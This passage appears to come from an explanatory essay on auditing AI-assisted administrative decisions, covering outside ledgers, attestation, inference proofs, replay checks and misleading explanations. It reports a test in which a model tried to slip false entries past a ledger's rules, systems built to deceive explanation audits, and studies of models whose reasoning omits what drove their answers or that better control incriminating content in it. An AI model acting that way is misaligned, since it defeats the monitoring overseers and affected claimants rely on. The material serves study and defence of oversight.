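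An outside ledger has its own blind spots:

- **Lies told to the model as well.** In one test, the harness reported failed software tests as passed to both the model and the record, so the message ledger contained the same lie. A separate log of how each program had ended exposed it in all 11 cases.
- **Reused text.** A model that knew the comparison rules tried to slip 100 false entries past them. The rules caught all 65 entries with new wording but none of the 35 that reused a genuine sentence. A stricter rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but wrongly flagged a few genuine records elsewhere.
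- **A dishonest operator.** Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. The model supplier's stored copies are a check on this, and they matched the ledger exactly for all 708 calls in the harder test. For two harnesses tested later, the supplier returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

The researchers retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours. A claimant may not appeal for weeks, so the agency would need to arrange in advance for someone to keep the copies.

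### Reconciling the disability claim

Agencies that pay a supplier for each use of a model already have a basic outside record. OpenAI's usage data include counts of requests and tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* reports token totals by the minute, hour or day, partly so that customers can check their own records against their bills. Both provide totals, without prompts or outputs.

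At roughly four characters per token, the claimant's 180-page file contains about 135,000 tokens. If the supplier reports both requests and tokens by the minute, a comparison for 9 June might look like this:

| Time | Agency's log | Supplier's usage record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:51 | No entry | One request, 135,000 tokens in and 1,100 out |
| 9:56 | No entry | One request, 135,000 tokens in and 1,200 out |
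| 10:02 | One run on the disability claim, with an 870-word summary | One request, 135,000 tokens in and 1,200 out |
| 14:20 | One run on another claim | No request |

The supplier's record shows two runs, shortly before the one the official used, that are missing from the log. The log also lists a run at 14:20 that the supplier did not count. The agency may have used another account for that run, or the entry may be false.

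The two earlier runs are suspicious but could be innocent. The agency's software may have repeated the request after losing its connection, or a colleague may have summarised a file of similar length. If the access log of the agency's document store shows the software opening the claimant's file at 9:51 and 9:56, the agency can hardly maintain that it ran the tool only once on her claim. The agency controls that log, but anyone hiding the extra runs would have had to think of changing it too.

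The tribunal would still not know what the two earlier summaries said. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls such an action covered but not recoverable, because the record shows that it happened but doesn't contain enough to reconstruct it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps similar records for its Bedrock model service, logging calls to a model by default (*Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*). Fuller logging is off by default and can send data only to storage in the customer's own account (*Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*). The agency would therefore control the only copy that could reveal the missing summaries.

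Matching totals would not prove that the log is complete either. An official could paste the file into a chatbot on a personal account, and neither the agency nor its supplier would record it. Requests from Anthropic's test page are not linked to an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, so a report on the summarising tool's key alone would miss them. The reviewer should ask for the whole organisation's usage and get it directly from the supplier, because the agency could edit a report it had downloaded. If the agency runs the model on its own computers, there is no supplier's record.

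### Receipts from outside services

An agent that makes payments or sends orders also leaves traces with the services it uses. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what it received and returned. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it has the service's signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt from an honest service.

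Each receipt proves one event, but the owner may not have all the receipts. If the log contains 20 and its operator returns 10, those 10 pass every check. The owner could download the whole log, use several independent logs, or require the log's operator to sign a statement that the list is complete. Figuera's first version does not guarantee a complete list. It also cannot detect actions that involve no participating service, or a false receipt from a service that colludes with the agent's operator.

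### Numbered requests and independent custody

Numbering the requests exposes an omission only if the missing record had already received its number. A log that jumps from 4,117 to 4,119 is missing an entry, and in Emirdag's format for AI agent records, such a gap makes verification fail. Emirdag treats a gap as evidence of suppression even if someone has compromised the software that captures each action. But the agent's operator runs that software, and if it never captures a run, the run gets no number and leaves no gap.

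An outside party should number each run before the model answers, so that officials cannot repeat a run and discard the outputs they dislike without leaving gaps in the numbering. The outside party also needs to keep the latest number, because deleting entries from the end of the log leaves no gap. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a log for AI systems that design DNA, with an entry count kept outside the log for the same reason.

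Numbering also fails when requests can bypass the point where numbers are assigned. In a simulation by Theodoro, 5% of an agent's actions bypassed it. The 95% interval calculated from the numbers should have contained the true total in about 475 of 500 trials, but it did so in only one.

An independent custodian can stop the agency from deleting entries later, but it receives only the entries the agency sends. Emirdag also concedes that if the operator and custodian collude, they can suppress records without being detected by anyone who relies on that custodian alone. The custodian would help more if it ran the connection between the agency and the model supplier, because it could then record each request itself.

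### Estimating how many entries are missing

When several logs are incomplete, their overlap can indicate how many runs are missing from all of them. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose 360 runs appear in both the agency's log and an outside log, 40 appear only in the agency's, and 18 appear only in the outside one. If the two logs miss runs independently, the estimated number missing from both is 40 × 18 ÷ 360 = 2.

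Theodoro tested a version of this by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that passed on the logs. On average, 6.8% of actions reached no log. The estimated range contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable tests. Another 23 tests had technical faults. If all of them are counted as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%, which is not enough to show that the method meets the study's 90% target.

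The good result depended on a different kind of evidence, the changes the agent had left in the system. When the range was calculated from only the two activity logs, which had failed together, it contained the true total in 10 of the 277 tests. In a separate simulation, where actions that left no visible change were a fifth more likely to go missing from the logs, the success rate fell to 19%, but the ranges looked almost as precise as before.

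A run that an official hides because of its output is missing for a reason, which violates the method's assumption. The estimate could help an inspector judge how unreliable an agency's logging is, but it is a poor way to catch an official who hides particular runs.

### Who pays for the second record

A count of model runs costs little because suppliers already keep one for billing. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* states that the basic log of calls has no additional cost. A small charity that uses a model through such a service can therefore get a second record without building anything.

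Keeping a second copy of the text takes more resources, though the technology's demands are still modest. The ledger that Dai and colleagues built needs about 230 lines of code, plus short rules for each record format. It has to store at least 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, and the version they ran stored 2.78 times as much. Routing each model call through the ledger added about a millisecond.

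Paying someone independent to run it is the larger expense. A custodian that the agency chooses and pays has a reason to please it, a familiar problem with financial auditors. A public audit office could run one service for many agencies, which would spread the cost and remove that dependence. The second copy would need the same access limits and deletion date as the agency's own. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. Counting runs could require only a claim number and a time.

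Signed receipts are harder to fund because the services would do the work while the agent's owner got most of the benefit. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests it might come through regulation, payment systems that require receipts, or customers willing to pay more for them.

A small organisation has little power to demand any of this once it depends on a supplier. Before signing the contract, it can ask who writes each record and whether its own auditor could obtain the records directly.

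An arbitrator working alone may have more difficulty than a small agency, because Anthropic's usage reports are for organisations with developer or enterprise accounts and an arbitrator may have only a personal subscription. An arbitral institution could provide the account and keep the usage record itself. That record would show how often the arbitrator used the model without revealing the deliberations, but it would not cover a second tool on the arbitrator's own laptop.

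## Proving which model produced the output

The supplier's usage record could show the tribunal how many times the agency ran a model, but not which model. The only evidence of which model ran is a line in the agency's own record, "Supplier's model, version of 11 February 2026". The agency's software copied the name from the supplier's reply, and nobody at the agency could check it.

One model name can cover several versions. A supplier can store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The hosting company Chutes does this in its "turbo" version of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Chutes discloses this, but a log entry reading "Gemma 4 31B" would not show which version ran. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, and that users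 cannot reliably tell from the answers.

Suppliers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies hosting the model Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of tool calling. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and caused some English prompts to produce Thai or Chinese characters. A customer's log could have shown the correct model name throughout.

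### The supplier's signed statement

The supplier could digitally sign a statement with each answer, giving the model version, the time, and hashes of the request and the output. The claimant's lawyer could then confirm that the agency had not changed the model's name or the summary. Signing each statement takes almost no computation.

The lawyer would still have only the supplier's word that this model ran. That may be enough in a benefits appeal, because the supplier has no stake in one disability claim. But the supplier would have a reason to hide having served every customer a cheaper substitute, and a supplier that has not noticed its own bug will sign a false statement in good faith. If the agency runs the model on its own computers, the statement comes from the agency and adds very little.

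### Committing to a rule in advance

An agency can also fix its decision rule before it decides any cases. The idea comes from *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a US law review article. The aim is procedural regularity, which means making decisions "under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case", according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library.

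A commitment lets the agency fix its rule without revealing it. The agency publishes a hash of the rule (its prompt, manual and model version) combined with a secret random value. At the appeal, it discloses the rule and the random value, and the judge recomputes the hash to check that the rule has not changed.

This requires almost no resources, and if the agency anchored the hash, the judge does not have to trust the agency about the rule's date. As with timestamped summaries, the agency could commit to several versions and later reveal whichever suited it, so it should publish one commitment for each period, in a place where everyone can count them.

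A commitment does not show that the agency followed the rule in a particular case. If the rule is simple, such as refusing any claim that scores below 15 points, the judge can apply it to the file herself. For secret or complicated rules, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk, proposes combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. The public could then check that "all decisions were made under the same policy". A 2016 blog post about the same work, *accountable algorithms*, argues that a system can be accountable even if all of it must stay secret, provided overseers work out what they need to know about it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies commitments to surveillance, where judges, police and technology companies would commit to actions they cannot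 yet disclose.

An agency that rents a closed model cannot commit to the model's weights because the supplier keeps them private. The supplier would have to publish that commitment.

### Remote attestation

Some processors can run software in an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine and its administrators. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software and files it loads. The chip signs this hash, called the *measurement*, with a built-in key, and a reviewer compares it with a list of approved components. Whoever requests the attestation also sends a random number for the chip to sign, so the operator cannot present an old attestation as new.

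*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, lists AMD, its firmware, standard cryptography and whoever physically holds the server among those the reviewer still has to trust. In a cloud data centre, the same company usually holds the server and runs the software that manages it. The protection is designed to work even if that software is hostile, but not if the company's staff attack the hardware. According to the primer, attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

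Attested models are already on sale. The hosting company Phala offers Gemma 4 31B with an attestation and a signed receipt containing hashes (Phala, *Google*, 2026). It charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.46 per million output tokens. At those prices, summarising the claimant's 135,000-token file would cost about two cents, though the agency might need a larger and more expensive model.

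### The grant-evaluation design

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, by Kemal Bicakci of Istanbul Technical University, applies attestation to a public agency that uses a model to score research proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor proposals to the model. An appeal board still has to be able to check which criteria the agency used. The design works as follows:

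1. The agency signs a manifest, a list of hashes of the approved model, criteria, prompt template and software, and places it in a public log.
2. When a proposal arrives, ordinary software hashes the original file, converts it to plain text and hashes that text. It removes hidden content, such as white text on a white page telling the model to award full marks, and reports what it found.
3. The protected environment starts, and the chip measures the model, criteria, prompt template, software and security settings.
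4. The model scores the proposal and gives reasons, an estimate of its uncertainty and a list of weaknesses.
5. The protected environment signs a bundle containing the output, the measurement, an outside timestamp, and hashes of the original file, the plain text, the complete model input and the output.
6. A human panel reads the bundle alongside the proposal and decides whether to fund it.

The applicant receives a score report and can look up the manifest, which contains only hashes. The auditor or appeal board receives the bundle and checks it against the manifest, the chip maker's certificates and the original proposal, without seeing the model's weights or the criteria. The auditor or board can therefore establish that the agency used the approved criteria, but someone has to read the criteria to judge whether they were fair.

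The panel makes the funding decision, records it separately from the model's output, and logs any disagreement with the scores. Bicakci presents the bundle, which contains nothing about how carefully the panel read the proposal, as evidence of the model's output.

A hostile reviewer should look hardest at step 2, because the conversion happens outside the protected environment. If the benefits agency used this design and the conversion dropped page 112 of the medical file, the chip would sign a valid bundle for a 179-page text. The hash of the original scan would match the claimant's copy, and the hash of the text would match what the model received. To find the missing page, the judge's expert would have to convert the scan again with the same software or read both versions.

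The manifest is also a weak point, because an agency that maintains it alone could approve whatever it was running. Bicakci would prefer that a regulator or another outside body keep it. He gives no measurements of how much the protected environment would slow the model down, and recommends that each agency measure this itself.

### Attacks on protected hardware

Attestation is reliable only if the chip's signing key stays secret. SecurityWeek reports that in 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract keys from protected environments made by Intel and AMD. These included attestation keys, which also allowed attackers to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI processors. With such a key, a dishonest operator could produce a valid attestation for a model that never ran in protected hardware.

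According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a mitigation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changes to the processor, but that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of these methods by the technology company noze, notes that Nvidia's documentation excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its protection covers. Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server processors.

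An attestation's value therefore depends heavily on who holds the server. If the benefits agency runs the model on its own premises, the people with physical access work for the party the claimant distrusts. A large cloud company's staff have less reason to falsify her summary and would find it harder to reach the machine unnoticed. Since a stolen key could also sign backdated attestations, the agency should anchor each one as soon as the chip produces it.

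### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reviewer check that a particular model produced an output, without having to trust the chip maker or the server's owner. The supplier publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. For each output, it computes a proof that those weights produced the output from the given input, without revealing the weights. The reviewer still has to trust that the proof software is sound, and she needs evidence that the commitment belongs to the model the agency approved.

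These proofs used to be far too slow for routine use. One 2025 system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, according to Karvonen and colleagues. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered the method impractical for grant evaluation. Three systems from later that year are much faster:

- Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, proved complete answers from two older models. Spreading the work over several machines raised their top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.
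- Attestable, an Israeli start-up founded in 2025, published early results in August. "We do not require the parties to trust each other," its chief executive says in CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*.
- Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype, in November. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

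| System | Model | Proving speed | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds |

The speeds are not directly comparable, because the models, the length of text and the test conditions differ. FlashProve reaches 110 tokens a second when proving 24 requests together, but about 17 for a single request. FlashProve and Attestable each used one Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres.

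For the disability claim, length is a bigger obstacle than speed. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is less than a page and a half of the medical file. Attestable's limit of about 16,000 tokens would cover 21 of the 180 pages. If FlashProve could handle the whole file at its single-request speed, the proof would take more than two hours, and the speed would probably fall as the text got longer.

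*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally. An agency could do that for a few disputed decisions, since FlashProve computes its proofs after the model has answered. It would need to save the exact input and output, and the supplier would need to have published its commitment beforehand. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of the work as "intermediate progress", which seems right because the system can prove a short letter but not the summary of a long file.

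A hostile reviewer's expert must also be able to examine the proof system. Anyone can inspect FlashProve's code. According to noze, as of 12 August Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything outsiders could use to repeat its tests.

A faster method checks only a sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the supplier commits to all the intermediate values the model computes, then reveals those along selected paths. For a model with 7 billion weights, making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an earlier system. A sample can miss a deviation, so this method suits repeated checks on a supplier better than a dispute about one summary.

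Applied to the summary of the medical file, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Whom the judge has to trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signed statement | The supplier | Almost nothing | The supplier may be wrong about its own system |
| Advance commitment | Nobody, for the content and date of an anchored rule | Almost nothing | The agency may not have followed the rule |
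| Remote attestation | The chip maker and whoever holds the server | About two cents with a small model | Someone may have extracted the signing key |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof software and whoever links the commitment to the approved model | At least 70 times the normal processor time | The file is too long for current systems |

### Why replay can give a different output

In a replay, the judge's expert runs the same model on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded summary. Even a genuine record can fail this test, although replay seems simpler.

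A model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and at temperatures above 0 it adds some randomness before choosing. The randomness comes from a starting number, the *seed*, so an expert who has the seed can reproduce the randomness. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so repeated runs should in theory produce identical outputs.

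Rounding can prevent a model from reproducing its output exactly when given the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI processors keep more digits but perform billions of such additions, and the order depends partly on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs.

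*Batch-invariant* computation fixes the order of the additions, however many requests the server is processing. The same model, software and type of processor then always produce identical output, and the expert only has to check whether the two texts match. This does not help if the expert's processor or software differs from the supplier's, so the record has to identify both. The supplier must also have used batch-invariant computation for the original run.

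### Checks that tolerate small differences

When an exact match is unrealistic, a reviewer can test whether the differences are small enough to be rounding error. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the supplier save a compressed record of the model's largest internal values as the model writes. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which would be about 10 kilobytes for the claimant's summary. The reviewer later feeds the prompt and the finished text through the model and checks whether the values are close enough to those in the record. In its own tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

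Karvonen and colleagues criticize TOPLOC for using a single threshold for all models, which they report misses small changes, such as some reductions in precision. They also identify a more serious problem for a hostile reviewer. The fingerprints show only that the model can process the text, not that it wrote it. An official could write a summary herself, run the genuine model over it to generate fingerprints, and pass the check.

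Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. The expert uses the same seed as the supplier and computes a final score for every possible token:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random value that the seed produces. The model should choose the token with the highest z. If the recorded token is different, the expert calculates how far its z falls below the highest one. Suppose the expert's run gives "cardiac" a z of 5.20 and "heart" a z of 5.19, and the recorded summary says "heart". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but not a gap of 4. The expert averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs known to be genuine.

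More than 98% of tokens normally match exactly, so a dishonest supplier has little room to change the output unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, while allowing at most 1% false alarms. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting weights cut to 4-bit precision, using 300 tokens of output. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models tested, the standard version could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the genuine runs came from different types of processor.

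The claimant's 1,200-token summary would probably be long enough to expose a heavily compressed model, but perhaps not a small change in settings. An expert could test hundreds of summaries together to get more text, but the result would then apply to the whole batch, and one false summary could go unnoticed among the genuine ones.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and detects the 4-bit weights from only two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show that the model chose the text, so the researchers recommend using both versions where the stakes are high.

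Replaying the claimant's file costs less than a dollar, because running a model costs only a few dollars per million tokens and the expert can feed in the whole text at once instead of generating it token by token. The agency's temperature setting of 0 also helps, since the expert needs no seed. But a supplier that knew reviewers tested only at temperature 0 could run the proper model at that setting and a cheaper one at all others. Karvonen and colleagues have also not tested their method on speculative decoding, a common speed-up technique that Chutes uses for its version of Gemma.

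Both versions of DiFR require the model's weights. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but only the supplier can replay a closed model. With a closed model, the claimant's expert would again be relying on the supplier, unless the supplier let an independent examiner use the weights under supervision.

### When the supplier has retired the model

Suppliers regularly withdraw old models, and an appeal can take years. If the version of 11 February 2026 no longer exists, nobody can rerun it to reproduce the summary. Running the next version would prove nothing about the original, because a different model would probably write a different summary. TOPLOC's fingerprints would also be useless, because the reviewer needs the original model's weights to compute the values to compare them with.

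An agency can avoid this by using an open model and keeping a copy. Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up roughly 60 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. The agency should also keep the software and note the type of processor. If the model is closed, the agency's contract can require the supplier to keep the weights until the last date for appeals or to deposit them with an independent custodian. In either case, publishing a hash of the weights when the decision is made would let the expert confirm that the stored copy is the right one.

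Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs remain more useful after a model is retired because a reviewer can check them without running the model. The agency needs to save the attestation with the chip maker's certificates and the manifest, or the proof with the commitment and the checking software. If the supplier may withdraw a closed model at short notice, the agency has a strong reason to obtain an attestation at the time of the decision.

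### Changing a fact and running the model again

Replay might also show whether the two-page limit or the guidance on older reports kept the specialist's letter out of the summary. The expert would change one of them and look for a difference in the output, whereas to authenticate the summary she keeps everything the same and looks for the same text.

She could remove the guidance, for example, or change the letter's date to make it two months old instead of 14. One run of each version would prove little, because rounding alone can alter the text. If she runs each version 20 times, and the summary mentions the letter once with the guidance and 17 times without it, the guidance very probably made the difference. The two sides should agree on the changes and the number of runs beforehand, so that neither can choose only the results that favor it.

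This test requires the original model, since a newer version might treat old reports differently, but it doesn't have to reproduce the original summary exactly. The test is much more informative when the model's output determines the decision. Changing the applicant's income and rerunning an automatic credit check can show whether she would have got the contract, but in the disability claim the test can show only whether the official would have received a different summary.

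None of these methods, from the supplier's signature to replay, shows that the output was right or that the decision-maker relied on it. The judge could have conclusive proof that the approved model wrote the summary, but the summary would still omit the specialist's letter. Official 2291 might also have refused the claim because of something she read elsewhere in the file.

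## Why explanations produced afterwards carry little weight

Even with proof of which model wrote the summary, the tribunal would want to know why the summary left out the specialist's letter. The agency can always produce an answer, either by asking the model or by running software that explains a model's outputs. Courts will not usually uphold a decision on reasons the agency adds later, but the agency could offer the answer as evidence of how its system works.

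Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations produced after a decision are of very little use when the two sides want different things. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant cannot contest. The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data. Bordt and colleagues argue that no single true reason exists for a complicated model's decision, so the applicant has no correct explanation to compare with the bank's and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

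### How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining systems that turn facts about a person, called features, into a score or decision. Both estimate how much each feature contributed to a single result.

LIME invents many people who differ slightly from the applicant and asks the system to decide each case. It then looks for a simple formula, g, that imitates the system, f, for people like her. It chooses the g that minimises

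Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the invented people x′, π gives more weight to those who most resemble the applicant, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The weights in g are the explanation.

SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. It takes the difference between her score and the group's average and divides it among the features, using a rule from game theory. Suppose a lender's score is income in thousands of euros plus twice the number of years at the current address. An applicant who earns €30,000 and moved in five years ago scores 40. The lender could compare her with either of two groups, both of which average 52:

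| Reference group | Average income | Average years at address | Contribution of income | Contribution of address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | €40,000 | 6 | −10 | −2 |
| Part-time workers | €28,000 | 12 | +2 | −14 |

Both rows correctly account for her 12-point shortfall, so the lender can tell her either that low income was the main reason or that her income counted in her favour.

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra €10,000 of income. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation in the Austrian phone contract case.

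### How far explanations disagree

Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on one model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large role to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. In another test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but SHAP explained their predictions differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. For a model that classified breast tumours with 96% accuracy, the SHAP explanations were hard to tell from those for the same type of model trained on random labels.

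Counterfactual explanations gave the explainer even more choice. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision.

These demonstrations use small public datasets, so they do not establish how often explanations disagree in practice. The methods also measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. A bank can therefore pick whichever method gives the most convenient answer and still defend its choice.

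To check whether the bank's explanation has any connection to how the system makes decisions, an outside examiner has to be able to submit test cases and see the results. But with that access she can test the system directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on data she has chosen. Bordt and colleagues conclude that she should do this and ignore the bank's explanations.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

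An operator can also build a system to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP explain decisions by testing a system on invented records, which often look unlike those of real people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that discriminated against real people but not when it detected an invented record. In one test, it classified real defendants as high or low risk by race alone, yet its explanations looked harmless.

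Such explanations can mislead experts. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a risk classifier that used race and gender, then wrote an explanation that left both out and listed features such as earlier jail terms. Specialists in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation instead of the real rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can match every decision and still mislead. If everyone in each postcode of a town were of the same race, a rule based on postcode could reproduce every decision of a system that used race.

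Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that a user can't detect a lie from a single explanation given by a remote system. They compare the system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but says it is because they are wearing white shoes. A woman he refuses can confirm that her shoes are white, but not that he refuses everyone who wears white shoes. For any one decision, a dishonest operator can find an innocent rule that gives the same result and present it as the reason. Finding one is easy, because half of all possible innocent yes-or-no rules give the required answer for any particular person.

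An explanation that hides the use of skin colour is exposed if two people who differ only in skin colour get different decisions. Such pairs can be rare. In a credit example, Le Merrer and Trédan swapped four sensitive features between applicants, and the decision changed in 4.25% of tests. Swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They estimate that a tester would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction, but their detection rates imply about 110 to 1,700. The published figures correspond to 99.9% confidence. A claimant with one refusal letter could not test that many pairs, though a regulator could if the operator did not limit the number of queries.

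### Newer attacks and defences

A detector from 2023 catches systems like those Slack and colleagues built, but Kumar and Kasyap (2026) report a newer kind that gets past it in *Crushing the Evidence*. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that detection methods cannot rule out explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), such deception remains possible as long as the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

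A more promising defence is to test decisions rather than explanations. An operator that recognises an audit can behave well until it ends. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the operator must decide a large set of cases without knowing which ones the auditor will use. To hide unfair treatment, it must falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. Bordt and colleagues recommended this kind of direct testing, and the protocol protects it better against cheating.

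### Written reasoning from language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agency might log this text as the reason for the output. Although the text comes before the answer, it can omit something that determined the answer, just as an explanation written afterwards can.

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the note. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

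Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Three ways of classifying acknowledgements in the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

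A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information in their answers. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an agency that saved only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on loans, job applications and university admissions, which are closer to a benefits claim than multiple-choice questions with planted hints. The study changed one fact at a time. In 2,500 loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion affected the decisions of Claude Sonnet 4, which approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence reversed a decision, the model's reasoning cited religion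 in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A reviewer who read either text alone would probably find it sensible.

The 12.4% rate is not typical, because Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for factors seldom mentioned in the reasoning and discarded any cited there more than 30% of the time. The result still shows that a fact can change realistic decisions and almost never appear in the log.

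Newer models have not removed the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report a better trend at Anthropic, whose own tests find less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. They distinguish three faults:

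- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification for it.
- The model needs to write the text in order to work out the answer, but the words do not describe the calculation.
- The model hides information in its choice of words.

Each fault requires a different test, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results for a full set of these tests. OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden information in Astra's reasoning.

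The agency may not have the original reasoning, because some suppliers release only a summary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising can remove doubts and corrections or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation written for users may differ even more from the original. The log should therefore identify which of these texts it contains. Davies and Bearman want developers to give the raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, but these would not normally include a claimant's lawyer.

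Some researchers think the hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention does not prove the hint had any influence. This is a fair objection to using the tests to measure faithfulness, but a loan applicant whose religion changed the result still could not discover that from the log.

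### Explanations as leads for further tests

Explanations do contain some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to decide cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

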